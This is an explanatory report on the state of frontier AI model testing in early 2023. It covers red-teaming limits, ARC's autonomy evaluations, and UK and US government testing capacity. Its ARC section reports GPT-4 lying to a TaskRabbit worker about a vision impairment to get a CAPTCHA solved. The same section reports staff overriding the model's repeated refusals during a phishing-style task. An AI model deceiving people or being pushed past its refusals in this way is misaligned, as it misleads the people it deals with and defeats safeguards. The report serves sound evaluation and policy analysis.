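Much of the work of running a benchmark is routine programming, such as sending thousands of questions, saving the answers, retrying when the connection fails and adding up the scores. By March 2023 anyone could get free software that did this. The research group EleutherAI had published its Language Model Evaluation Harness in 2021, and Stanford had released HELM's code along with every prompt and answer. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it also released Evals, a program for creating and running benchmarks and examining the model's answers one by one.

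With such a program, a civil servant who could write a little code might test a model on a department's own questions within days. These questions would have the advantage that no developer had trained on them. But the free software handled perhaps the easiest part of the job. The civil servant would still have to choose the questions and judge whether free-form answers about an unfamiliar subject were right.

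### Red teaming through an API

An outside team could attack a model by hand in ChatGPT, or write a program to send many variations of an attack through an API. The team could start with the 38,961 attacks Anthropic had published. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that such testing lets an auditor examine a system prospectively, so a government would not have to wait for complaints.

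Outside testing was harder in practice because the developer controlled the service and could see everything the tester sent. OpenAI initially admitted customers to GPT-4's API from a waiting list. It could close an account that triggered its monitoring, and its terms of use restricted some kinds of testing. It could also change the model between tests, which would make results hard to reproduce.

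Then there is the question of how much a clean result proves. Suppose a tester sends a model 300 prompts and gets no harmful answer. If the true failure rate is p and each prompt is an independent trial, the probability of seeing no failure in n prompts is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a model gives no harmful answers to 300 test prompts, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is about 1%. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a hundred would still pass this test about one time in twenty. If users sent that model a million such prompts a day, it would give about 10,000 harmful answers.

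A 1% failure rate might be acceptable for rude replies but not for a rare and severe harm, because one useful answer to one determined person may be enough to cause it. To bring the bound on the failure rate down to one in a million, the tester would need about three million answers without a failure. HELM's queries to text-davinci-002 cost about 1.6 cents each on average, so three million would cost about $47,000. Checking the answers at ten seconds each would take one person more than four years of full-time work, and a program that checked them faster would miss some failures.

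A government could solve both of those problems with money. The formula also assumes that the test prompts resemble real use, which is harder to ensure. Attackers choose prompts to make the model fail, and once someone finds a jailbreak, thousands of people can copy it. An evaluator who asks 300 polite questions about chemistry would learn almost nothing about how often that jailbreak works. The prompts also need to differ from each other, since 300 rewordings of one question provide much less information than 300 separate questions. For these reasons, the 3/n rule is best used to check claims of safety. If a developer or an official reports that a model passed 300 tests, the rule gives the strongest conclusion they could draw under favourable assumptions.

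The US government's main red-teaming initiative of the period relied on a large number of participants to make the tests varied. On 4 May 2023 the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and four other companies would let the public test their models at DEF CON, an annual hacker convention in Las Vegas. Scale AI supplied the platform, and the White House expected thousands of people to take part. The event took place in August, too late to give either government any test results in early 2023. It could reveal failures that a small team would not think of, but the companies took part voluntarily, and most visitors were not weapons specialists.

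### Models with available weights

By the end of 2022, researchers who wanted to examine or retrain a model themselves could choose from several large ones, including OPT-175B and BLOOM. LLaMA was more convenient because it was smaller than other models of similar ability. Meta's paper, *LLaMA*, reports that the 13-billion-parameter version outperformed GPT-3 on most benchmarks, and that the 65-billion version was competitive with DeepMind's Chinchilla and Google's PaLM. Stanford had been unable to test Chinchilla or PaLM, but with LLaMA an outside team could at least study a model of similar ability.

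The hardware requirements fell quickly after the weights leaked. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that one user ran the largest version on a single A100. At two bytes each, its 65 billion weights would take up 130 gigabytes, too much for even an 80-gigabyte A100, so the user presumably stored each weight less precisely. At one byte each, they would take up 65 gigabytes and fit. Such compression may slightly change a model's answers, so a careful tester would compare the compressed model with the original.

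LLaMA came without the safety training of a commercial chatbot, which made it useful for testing what knowledge a model of that size contained. Meta had found that fine-tuning it to follow instructions gave promising results. A government team could have built its own assistant, trained it to refuse dangerous requests, and then tried to undo that training. Meta argued that restricted access had held back work on the robustness and bias of large models.

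In HELM, models with public weights were consistently less accurate than the best closed models, so failing to find a dangerous ability in LLaMA would not have shown that GPT-4 lacked it. Finding one would have been more informative, because developers of better models would have had good reason to look for it in theirs.

### The Alignment Research Center's tests

One outside group, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), got early access to the frontier models GPT-4 and Claude to test for a dangerous capability, the ability to survive and spread without human help. A model with this ability could earn money, use it to rent computers, install copies of itself on them and adapt when something went wrong. OpenAI described the GPT-4 tests in its system card. Three days later, on 17 March 2023, *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* gave more information about the tests of both models. ARC's evaluation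 team has since become the independent organisation METR.

A language model only produces text, so ARC had to connect GPT-4 to a program that could carry out its commands. According to OpenAI, the two ran in a simple loop in which the model wrote a command, the program carried it out, and the result became part of the model's next input. The model could also reason step by step and hand tasks to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this system, given a cloud server, a little money and an account with a language model API, could make more money, copy itself and become harder to shut down.

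In ARC's preliminary tests, GPT-4 was ineffective at this, though it had some partial successes. In the most famous one, it needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out of websites, and asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, to solve it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker provided the solution. The episode is good evidence that the model could produce a useful lie when a task called for one. It is only weak evidence that the model could carry out such a task alone, because an ARC employee relayed the messages.

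ARC had access to several early versions of GPT-4, but it could not fine-tune them and did not have the version OpenAI later released. The released version could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems, and both improvements were relevant to the weaknesses that had limited the early versions. So when OpenAI released GPT-4, nobody outside the company had tested that version for this ability.

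ARC's team published its methods and more systematic results later in 2023. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* describes four agents, each a model combined with a program that let it act. Two used the released GPT-4, one used an early version of GPT-4 and one used Claude. The team gave each agent 12 tasks, from finding a password in a computer's files to stealing a student's university login by email. The student had agreed to be the target, and staff intercepted the messages.

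The agents succeeded in 9 of the 48 runs, and the best agent completed four tasks. All four agents found the password. At least one also made a phone call through an online service, listed the BBC's most-read articles and looked up an election result on Wikipedia. None completed any of the other eight tasks, which included creating a working Bitcoin wallet and installing a language model on a rented server.

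In the email task, a GPT-4 agent researched a different person with the same name, made an unconvincing copy of Harvard's login page and then got stuck trying to sign up for web hosting. The model refused to continue ten times, and staff replaced each refusal with a sentence agreeing to go on. This was an easy way to find out what the model could do if it were willing, though OpenAI could have provided a version that did not refuse.

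The team argued that the results were reassuring because all 12 tasks should be easier than surviving and spreading in the real world. An agent capable of that would therefore complete most or all of the tasks, and the team's agents fell far short. This is a reasonable argument about those agents but a weaker one about GPT-4, because someone else could build a better agent from the same model. The team acknowledged this and added that fine-tuning could produce much more competent agents, even if it was done for another purpose.

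Each agent also attempted each task only once. Suppose a small change to the instructions gave an agent a 5% chance of success each time. A single attempt would fail 95 times in 100, but someone willing to try 60 versions would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers can try again, so a test meant to rule out an ability should give the model many attempts and count the best result. ARC's team described its work as a pilot, and it was valuable as one because it gave governments a written method, with tasks and scoring rules, that they could have adapted.

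ARC showed that a small non-profit could do this work, but only while developers cooperated. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023, then none until GPT-4o in August 2024. METR takes no payment for the evaluations, though companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. It has also tested models without a developer's involvement, including two from the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025.

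### Why chemical, biological and cyber risks were hardest to test

The model refused most often on these subjects, which hid what it could do for someone who later found a jailbreak or stole the weights. OpenAI's specialists could measure this ability because they had early versions that still answered. Outsiders had to get past the safeguards first, and when an answer was vague, they could not tell whether the model lacked the knowledge or was still partly refusing.

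Marking the answers was also difficult. A detailed answer key for building a weapon, unlike one for a mathematics benchmark, would be dangerous to publish. Some of the best questions and answers would be classified, yet a tester using an API would have to send the questions to a company's computers. Experts may disagree about whether an unfamiliar chemical procedure would work, and the only certain way to find out is to try it in a laboratory, which would usually be unsafe and illegal.

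Correct information is also not enough to build a weapon. OpenAI pointed out that a weapon-maker needs controlled materials and laboratory equipment, and its specialists did not try to estimate how likely anyone was to use GPT-4 for this purpose. A convincing study would compare people who had the model with similar people who had only a search engine, and measure how far each group got. That takes volunteers, secure premises and months of work. In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues called for tests of dangerous capabilities, but an outside team could not download a finished test of this kind the way it could download MMLU.

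Cyber risk was somewhat easier to test, since a program can check whether an attack on a practice computer worked. Testers still needed enough engineering skill to connect the model to the usual hacking tools, and an isolated network, because attacking somebody else's system is a crime. OpenAI's experts found that GPT-4 was no better than existing tools at scouting a network or exploiting its flaws, but they largely tested it in short conversations with a limited amount of text in view. An outside team would have had to build a better agent to learn whether it would change that result.

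## Who in the UK's civilian departments could test a large model?

Several civilian bodies in the UK worked on AI in early 2023, but none appears to have had a team for testing large language models. Their staff wrote policy, advised ministers and encouraged organisations to use AI responsibly. Some could probably have run a public benchmark with free software, but the results would not have shown whether GPT-4 could help someone make a weapon.

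Sam Cannicott, a civil servant, led the Office for AI and had earlier been a deputy director at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Sam Cannicott*. The Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) of 28 November records him telling the House of Lords that evaluating frontier models "at the moment really only sits in the hands of industry". He was explaining the purpose of the government's new AI Safety Institute, which gave him a reason to stress the gap. But the committee had just been asking who in government did what on AI, so if either of his old teams had tested a frontier model, this was an obvious moment to mention it.

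### The Office for AI and the AI Council

The Office for AI was a policy unit. A ministerial answer, reproduced on the parliament-tracking website Parallel Parliament as *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes it as a joint unit of the business department (BEIS) and the culture and digital department (DCMS), reporting to directors in both. Its brochure, *Showcasing Artificial Intelligence in the United Kingdom*, gives its mission as driving the "responsible and innovative uptake" of AI. Staff did this by working with outside organisations and making recommendations on data, skills and adoption. The brochure credits at least ten people by name but doesn't give their professions.

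In the first half of 2023 the Office was responsible for the AI white paper, was setting up the Foundation Model Taskforce, and was planning a regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. This work required an understanding of law, economics and government. The Office could have commissioned a test, but running one was not part of its mission.

The AI Council, a group of outside experts, had more technical knowledge. One member, Neil Lawrence, was a professor of machine learning at Cambridge who had worked on Amazon's supply chain. But the council's role was to advise ministers. A Cambridge web page, *AI Council*, lists some of its advice. In December 2022 the council wrote to the science minister asking for an action plan to "secure advantage" in large language models. In April 2023 it produced a briefing paper on what a national capability in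 foundation models should do, and in June it wrote to the technology secretary about the challenges of AI.

The government then disbanded the council. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, told the Communications and Digital Committee that the council's members had reached the end of their terms and that meeting quarterly was too slow. He said officials were always "preparing for the next meeting or responding to the previous one". He preferred a pool of experts, including former council members, whom the department could consult when it needed to.

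The computer scientist Wendy Hall told the Lords that the council had written to the minister about language models in 2022, contrary to suggestions that it had failed to alert the government. The December letter supports her account. Camrose accepted that the council had kept the government informed, and one of his officials, Lizzie Greenhalgh, said its advice had helped bring about the taskforce. Ministers therefore had expert advice within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so ignorance of the technology doesn't explain why they had no testers six months later. But in that letter the council urged the government to secure an advantage, and a minister could have acted on it without hiring anyone to look for dangerous capabilities.

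### The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) worked on the subject closest to testing. The House of Lords (2024) noted that the centre ran a programme on AI assurance, meaning the checks an organisation uses to show that its AI system is, for example, accurate or fair. In 2021 the centre published a plan for an assurance industry, which it expected to grow significantly. In December 2022 it reported on what was holding companies back from using such checks, and in June 2023 it published a collection of assurance techniques.

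The centre was thus trying to help a market of private testers develop. That could work well for a bank that wants its lending software checked, because the bank can show the tester the whole system and has a clear idea of what a wrong decision looks like. It was much less useful for frontier models, which had few outside auditors and almost no finished tests for severe dangers.

The CDEI is the only one of the older bodies with an exact published headcount. It had 29.9 full-time equivalent staff at the end of March 2023, according to a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025). Thirteen were in grade A and nine in grade B. The department withheld the numbers for the remaining grades, about eight people in all, because each grade had so few staff that readers might have identified them.

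It isn't clear from the pay grades how many of the 30 were data scientists. About ten skilled people might have been able to repeat Stanford's HELM study, so the CDEI could perhaps have benchmarked the public models if it had employed the right people and dropped a good part of its other work. It would still have been a long way from testing for weapons or hacking. According to an earlier answer on Parallel Parliament, its successor, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, had about 32.9 staff a year later. The unit had grown by only about three people in the year when governments became most worried about language models, which suggests that ministers did not see it as the place to build a testing team.

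### Downing Street's data scientists and the Alan Turing Institute

The prime minister's office had its own data science team, known as 10DS. According to the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), which was called the Foundation Model Taskforce until September, the taskforce was working with 10DS to get its researchers the computing they needed to fine-tune models and study their internals. This is good evidence that Downing Street had engineers who could help an evaluation team, but it does not show that they had evaluated a language model themselves. The work also came some months after ChatGPT had made the need clear.

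The Incubator for AI, a second technical team at the centre of government, did not exist until November 2023, when it started with 30 employees (Trendall, 2024, *AI unit grows to more than 40 staff after move to DSIT*).

The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, is largely publicly funded but is outside government. Its incoming chief executive, Jean Innes, described some of its work to the Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 12 September (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). The institute had written guidance with the Information Commissioner, the UK's privacy regulator, on how to explain decisions made with AI. It was also involved in the AI Standards Hub, a forum for technical standards, and in an observatory for online harms, which found that half of the abusive tweets in its data went to 12 Premier League footballers.

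A study like that needs some of the same skills as testing a model for toxicity, since somebody has to define abuse and then classify a large number of messages. But it measures what people write to footballers, not a model's answers. Innes did not describe any test of a frontier model. She said most of the leading work was happening in industrial laboratories and that government could not deal with it in the way it always had. She had not yet started the job, so her examples are not a full list of what the institute's researchers could do.

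### One researcher among 1,500

In February 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) out of parts of BEIS and DCMS. DSIT took over AI policy and later housed the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ian Hogarth, the taskforce's chair, wrote in its 7 September report that DSIT employed roughly 1,500 civil servants, and that when he arrived in June only one of them was a frontier AI researcher, with three years' experience in the field.

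The researcher was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD in AI at Cambridge to join the department in April. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Nitarshan Rajkumar*, he had been an AI researcher at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, and a software engineer at startups in San Francisco.

The total of 1,500 is probably a little low. *DSIT made up of 800 DCMS staffers and 935 from BEIS* (Trendall, 2023) reported a minister's figures for early June, which add up to about 1,735. The minister warned that the number could change before staff formally transferred in the middle of the month. The higher total makes no practical difference, because the department would still have had one researcher.

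The count of one deserves more scrutiny, because Hogarth described it differently on different occasions:

- On 7 September 2023 he wrote that there had been just one "frontier AI researcher".
- On 12 September he told the Communications and Digital Committee that there had been one researcher "with a background in machine learning".
- In May 2024, in the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), he wrote that there had been "just one AI researcher".

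The September 7 wording is the easiest to believe. The 2024 version would be wrong if anyone from the CDEI, or any analyst elsewhere in the department, had ever done AI research. Hogarth did not publish a definition or explain how he counted. He could easily have missed somebody, since the department was only four months old and a policy official with a doctorate in machine learning might not have had "researcher" in their job title.

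On the other hand, Hogarth's idea of frontier experience was not very strict. Rajkumar came from universities and startups, not from OpenAI or DeepMind, and by September Hogarth was counting people with anything from "PhD-level through to professor-level experience" in the field. He found only one person, even though a doctoral student in the right subject would have qualified. That count would mean little if he had applied a very narrow test, because hardly anyone outside the frontier developers would have passed it.

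The count is also easy to misread as covering the whole government, when it leaves out Downing Street, the regulators, the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and the Turing Institute. DSIT was the right place to look for people who worked on AI policy, but there was no particular reason for the state's data scientists to work there.

Hogarth also stood to benefit from a low number, because his job was to build a research team and a low starting point made his progress look better. In the same report he measured the state's capacity by combined years of experience, and said that this had grown by an order of magnitude in 11 weeks. That measure is very sensitive to a low starting point. If a department has one researcher with three years' experience and hires one professor with 15, its combined experience rises sixfold.

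People other than Hogarth give the count some support. In autumn 2023 an MP or peer asked how many AI researchers worked in DSIT, and the answer, on Parallel Parliament, was 14, all in the taskforce. So the department counted no AI researchers elsewhere, even after several months of hiring. The figure may well have come from Hogarth's own team, but ministers have a duty not to mislead Parliament. Innes, who had worked in a government department and gained nothing from making Hogarth's starting point look low, told the Communications and Digital Committee that it was hard for government to find people who understood these issues, particularly in a hurry.

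The date of Rajkumar's arrival is less certain. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reported in August 2024 that he was leaving after two years as an adviser to the department "and its predecessor", and he also wrote of two years in the civil service. That would put his start in 2022, but Hogarth dates it to April 2023, 16 months before the report. Rajkumar may have rounded up, or he may have had an earlier role before he joined full time. If Hogarth is right, the department had no frontier researcher when OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023.

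Rajkumar's role in the department matters more than when he joined. Hogarth told the Lords that Rajkumar was the technology secretary's special adviser, and later called him her AI policy adviser. Colleagues credit him with creating the AI Safety Institute, the international AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and a programme of public supercomputers. This was all policy work, and a lot for one person. So although DSIT employed one person who could have tested a language model, it probably employed nobody to do so.

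Despite its faults, Hogarth's count is good evidence about DSIT, the department that was writing the UK's AI policy. Even if he had missed four or five people, DSIT would still have had far fewer than the 15 to 35 employees who probably spent much of their time on evaluation at OpenAI, and those people would have been scattered across policy teams with other work to do. They could have run some benchmarks on GPT-4 once OpenAI let them off the waiting list, but they could not have built new tests for several dangerous abilities and run them at the same time.

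### The taskforce before it had a chair

Sunak's government first announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in March 2023, in an update to its foreign and security policy, and announced an initial £100 million for it on 24 April. In the press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, ministers compared it to the taskforce that had bought the country's COVID-19 vaccines. The new taskforce would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. The money was for "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement", and the first pilots in public services were due within six months.

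In the press release, the government promised work on the safety and reliability of models, but it did not mention a research team or a plan to test models for dangerous capabilities. The taskforce did not yet have a chair. Ministers expected to name one that summer, and until then Matt Clifford, chair of the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, would advise them on setting up the taskforce.

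Civil servants from the Office for AI did the preparatory work. Lawrence also convened a group for DSIT to suggest projects for the taskforce, and its suggestions fit the April plan. He told the Communications and Digital Committee that some of the ideas involved working closely with the people who deploy such systems, for example in public-facing call centres. The group had no idea for a defence project because people in that field were hard to reach.

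A month after the announcement, the government still had little to show. On 17 May an MP asked what it was doing to support research on language models. Paul Scully, a junior technology minister, repeated the £100 million announcement and described what the taskforce "will" do, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) shows. Recruiting people to spend the money takes much longer than announcing it, especially when they can earn several times more elsewhere.

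Hogarth was appointed on 18 June, just under eight weeks after the funding was announced. The job was unpaid, and he continued to work as an investor while doing it. He had holdings in AI companies, and the UK government said he would sell those in companies that built foundation models or tools to make them safe. Hogarth told the Lords that he and DSIT's most senior civil servant had gone through every investment he had made.

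Before that date, the taskforce consisted of a budget, a temporary adviser and some policy officials setting it up. It had no research team, and Hogarth later wrote that it had begun "from a standing start". The government came to treat June as the beginning. In the answer that gave the number of researchers as 14, it said that the prime minister had launched the taskforce in June "to build an AI research team inside government".

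The figures for the following months show how little there was to begin with. The last two rows draw on the second progress report from Hogarth (2023), in *Frontier AI Taskforce*, and on the AI Safety Institute:

| Date | Researchers | Combined frontier experience |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 (all of DSIT) | 1 | 3 years |
| Early September 2023 | 10 | Over 50 years |
| Autumn 2023 | 14 | Not stated |
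| 30 October 2023 | Not stated | 150 years |
| May 2024 | Over 30 | Not stated |

The department found ten researchers in less than three months, so it could presumably have found some of them in the winter if it had started looking when ChatGPT came out. The taskforce also relied heavily on outsiders at first. In September it announced partnerships with the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team, which had tested GPT-4 and Claude, and with Trail of Bits, a security company. Heidy Khlaaf, who was to lead the work at Trail of Bits, had previously led OpenAI's safety evaluation of Codex, a model that writes code. Two of the UK's first sources of testing expertise had therefore gained much of their experience on OpenAI's models.

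In November 2023 the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, and in February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced in July 2026 that the institute would move to the Cabinet Office and that other departments would take over the rest of DSIT's work.

### The 23 staff in DSIT's central functions

DSIT had a second group whose name suggests a testing team. The March 2023 white paper left AI regulation to existing regulators and promised that central government would support them with "central functions". These included assessing risks across the economy, looking out for new ones and helping regulators apply the same principles.

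The department took some time to set them up. UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a ministerial statement of 19 September, announced that the first of them, a central AI risk function, now existed. In November Greenhalgh told the Communications and Digital Committee that the department was still establishing the others. When the committee asked about staffing, DSIT said 23 people worked in them. Ten evaluated risk, and 13 worked on AI analysis, coordination with regulators and delivery.

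In its report, the House of Lords committee called the pace inadequate and said that in November the regulators did not seem to know what was happening with the teams that were supposed to help them.

The ten people who evaluated risk worked mainly on a register of the risks that AI posed to the country, and did not evaluate models themselves. Greenhalgh described them as people from regulatory and legal backgrounds, economists and AI forecasters. To fill in an entry on cyberattacks, such a team has to judge how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do. Knowing what the latest model can do for a hacker would help, and Cannicott told the committee that the AI Safety Institute's tests would provide this information.

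In early 2023 the department did not yet have even these 23 people working in central functions, because ministers only proposed the functions at the end of March. Any officials already doing similar work would have had to rely on what the developers published, with no agreed standard for judging it. Late in the year Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the Lords that there were still no agreed warning signs for catastrophic risks from AI, and no tests that came close to even the first stage of a drug trial.

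## What could NIST and other US civilian agencies test?

By early 2023, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, had more than 20 years' experience of testing commercial AI. The UK's civilian departments had no such agency. NIST mainly does measurement work, such as keeping official US time and checking the strength of materials, but it also runs a large public test of face recognition software. It had no comparable test for language models in early 2023, and several features that the face recognition test relied on would not have worked for GPT-4.

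### How the face recognition test worked

A face recognition program compares photographs and gives a score for how alike two faces are. NIST has tested such programs since 2000, and developers can now submit one whenever they are ready. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions*, describe how NIST handles a submission, and NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) adds the legal terms. The steps are:

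1. The developer signs an agreement and sends NIST an encrypted copy of its program in compiled form, which NIST can run but not easily read.
2. NIST runs the program on sample images and checks that the output is identical to what the developer got on its own machines.
3. NIST times the program and asks for a faster one if it is too slow.
4. NIST runs the program on large collections of photographs that the developer has not seen.
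5. NIST publishes the results under the developer's name, alongside those of other programs.

Several rules make the test hard to game. The program may not contact a server or learn from the test images. If NIST catches it trying to connect, NIST stops testing everything from that developer and deletes the developer's reports. A developer may normally submit only once every four months, because each published score reveals a little about the hidden photographs, and daily submissions would let a developer slowly tune a program to them. A developer also can't hide a bad result, since it can withdraw without a public record only before NIST receives the program.

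Patrick Grother, the NIST computer scientist who runs the test, explained to GCN (2018), a publication on government technology, that no single percentage can express a program's accuracy. Whoever uses the program has to choose a threshold, t, and treat any pair of photographs that scores t or higher as a match. This can go wrong in two ways:

false match rate = (pairs of different people scoring t or higher) ÷ (all pairs of different people)

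false non-match rate = (pairs of the same person scoring below t) ÷ (all pairs of the same person)

Raising the threshold reduces false matches but makes the program miss more true ones. A developer who advertised only one of the two error rates could make almost any program look good.

NIST also breaks the errors down by type of photograph and by group of people, which is how it found the demographic differences that impressed Whittlestone and Clark. According to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, the demographic study covered nearly 200 programs from nearly 100 developers and used more than 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. NIST could also adapt the test quickly. When the COVID-19 pandemic made masks common, staff drew artificial masks on photographs they already had. By the end of November 2020, they had published results for 152 programs, including 65 that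 developers had submitted since mid-March.

### Why the method does not fit a language model

NIST's face recognition test depends on NIST having a copy of the software. The leading developers offered their best language models over the internet, if at all, so NIST would have had to send its questions to the developer's computers. The developer could have kept a copy after the first round, and the questions would no longer have been secret. To test GPT-4 the way it tested face recognition software, NIST would have needed the model's weights, which OpenAI had strong commercial reasons not to share, and enough GPUs to run them.

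Face recognition results are also easy to check. NIST knows who is in each photograph, so a computer can mark whether a program was right about any two of them. A thousand photographs of different people make 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 pairs. If a program made no false matches in that many independent trials, the 3/n rule would put the upper bound on its false match rate at about six in a million. The real bound would be looser, because pairs that share a photograph are not independent. By contrast, a thousand prompts to a language model produce only a thousand answers, and somebody has to read each one and decide whether it is dangerous.

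A test score is also a weaker guide to real-world performance for a language model than for a face recognition program. Photographs from different visa applications look much alike, so a program's performance in the test is a good guide to its performance at the border. Grother and colleagues note that customers almost always use face recognition programs without further training. Customers of a language model, by contrast, write their own instructions for it, connect it to other software and sometimes fine-tune it, while the developer keeps updating it. NIST could have published a score for GPT-4 in March that was accurate then but out of date by June.

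Other parts of the method would have transferred well. NIST keeps its test data secret, tests every system under the same conditions and requires that results be published. These rules address the leaked questions and selective reporting that were problems for public benchmarks. NIST also usually reports two error rates, which for chatbots could have been how often a model answered dangerous requests and how often it refused harmless ones. OpenAI had struggled with a model that made both mistakes.

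NIST could probably have used an ordinary API account to run a better version of a public knowledge benchmark, with new questions for each round. Testing what models knew about weapons would have been harder. NIST's face recognition test works because the government holds photographs that developers lack. The equivalent for weapons is classified knowledge, which was held mainly by defence bodies and the Energy Department's laboratories.

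### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's best-known work on AI in early 2023 was a guidance document, the AI Risk Management Framework. NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions* traces it to the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, in which Congress told the agency to write a framework for reducing the risks of AI systems. NIST asked for ideas in July 2021, held three workshops, and published drafts in March and August 2022, before ChatGPT came out. It released version 1.0 in January 2023, along with a "playbook" of suggestions for using it.

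The framework is for any organisation that builds or uses AI, and it divides the work into four functions. For a hospital that wants a chatbot to sort patients by urgency, they would look roughly like this:

- **Govern:** The hospital decides who is responsible for the chatbot and what its rules on AI are.
- **Map:** Staff write down what the chatbot is for, who will use it and whom it could harm.
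- **Measure:** They choose ways to measure those risks, test the chatbot before it meets patients and keep checking it afterwards.
- **Manage:** They decide which risks to reduce, which to accept and whether to use the chatbot at all.

This is sensible advice, and a hospital that followed it would probably catch some bad products. But the framework is voluntary, and NIST does not check whether anyone follows it. It includes no test questions for models and no pass mark. Each organisation picks its own measurements and decides how much risk it will tolerate, so two developers could both follow the framework and reach opposite decisions about releasing the same model. A developer that wanted to know whether its model could help someone make a pathogen would find advice to measure that risk, but would have to design the test itself.

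The framework gave companies and officials a common vocabulary. Writing it taught NIST's staff a good deal about how organisations handle AI, which is different from knowing how to get the best performance out of GPT-4.

In the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, Congress also directed NIST to set up testbeds (controlled environments for running tests) for "robust and trustworthy" AI and to expand its scientific staff. Congress then provided little money for this work.

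### NIST's AI staff and budget

In March 2023, NIST's *Fiscal Year 2024 Budget Submission to Congress* (2023) forecast how many benchmarks the agency would evaluate on new AI testbeds. The forecast was one in 2024, rising to ten in 2028, if Congress approved an extra $5 million for AI, and none in any year otherwise. NIST was asking for money, so it had good reason to give a low figure for what it would do without it, and the forecast leaves out tests that it already ran, such as the one for face recognition. But even with the extra money, NIST expected to evaluate only one benchmark in the first year, when Stanford had already tested 30 models on 42 scenarios.

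The $5 million request was smaller than those of previous years. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2021 Budget Submission to Congress* (2020) gives a base of 15 posts and $23.9 million for a programme that combined AI with some smaller items. NIST asked for another $27.4 million, $25 million of it for AI. Congress gave AI an extra $6.5 million, according to NIST's *Budget Update*. In its *President's FY 2022 Budget Request to Congress*, NIST asked for $15 million more, and the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that Congress told NIST to keep AI funding at least level. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2023 Budget Submission to Congress* (2022) repeats the request for $15 million, on a base of 22 posts and $30.4 million.

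That $30.4 million equals the 2021 base plus the $6.5 million increase, so NIST's AI budget had apparently risen once and then stayed flat while language models improved from GPT-3 to ChatGPT. The table gives the figures by US fiscal year, which starts the previous October. The last entry comes from FedScoop, a government technology news site.

| Fiscal year | AI posts and budget before any increase | Increase requested | What Congress did |
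|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 15 posts, $23.9 million (with some non-AI work) | 24 posts, $27.4 million | Added $6.5 million for AI |
| 2022 | About $30 million | $15 million | Asked for at least level funding |
| 2023 | 22 posts, $30.4 million | 16 posts, $15 million | Little or no increase, by Anthropic's reading |
| 2024 | Not listed separately | $5 million and a share of 43 posts | Up to $10 million for an AI Safety Institute |

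NIST's 22 posts were about as many as OpenAI had for evaluation, probably 15 to 35, but most of NIST's AI specialists seem to have done other work. In its 2023 request, NIST listed 16 posts it wanted to fill. About four were for computer scientists, statisticians and mathematicians, ten were for people who would apply AI to manufacturing, materials, communications and infrastructure, and two were for support staff. If the existing 22 had a similar mix, perhaps six of them worked on measuring AI in general. NIST did not say that any of them worked on language models.

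Only about $1.2 million of the $23.9 million in the 2021 base paid the salaries of permanent employees, while $7 million went to grants and $5 million to equipment. The count of 22 posts may also leave out people whom NIST paid from other budgets, possibly including some of the face recognition team. The figure is therefore a reasonable guide to the size of NIST's dedicated AI programme, but a poor guide to how many NIST scientists understood machine learning.

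Laurie Locascio, NIST's director, defended the agency's 2024 budget request before the House science committee in May 2023. AI was among the technologies NIST wanted to concentrate on, but it requested only $5 million for AI, about 7% of the $68.7 million for new research programmes reported in Nextgov's *Setting Emerging Tech's Standards Dominates NIST's 2024 Goals* (2023). It also requested $30 million to replace heating and air-conditioning systems. NIST said the AI money would support testbeds, standards and research on trustworthy AI, but did not mention language models.

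### Anthropic's memo

Anthropic thought NIST's request was much too small. In its April 2023 memo, *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST*, it urged Congress to give the agency $15 million and 22 posts more than it had in 2023, including whatever NIST had already requested, which would double the staff working on AI. The extra $15 million was about an eighth of the £100 million that the UK announced for its taskforce the same month.

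Anthropic suggested that NIST use the money to catalogue existing evaluations, check whether they were scientifically sound and design new ones. NIST could also build a testbed for language models, modelled on the face recognition test. Developers would use it voluntarily to catch problems before release and to compare their models with the best available. Anthropic did not say whether developers would hand over their weights or let NIST test through an API, although the value of secret questions depends on which they do. It also did not mention weapons or hacking, even though its own biosecurity testing had probably been running for about three months.

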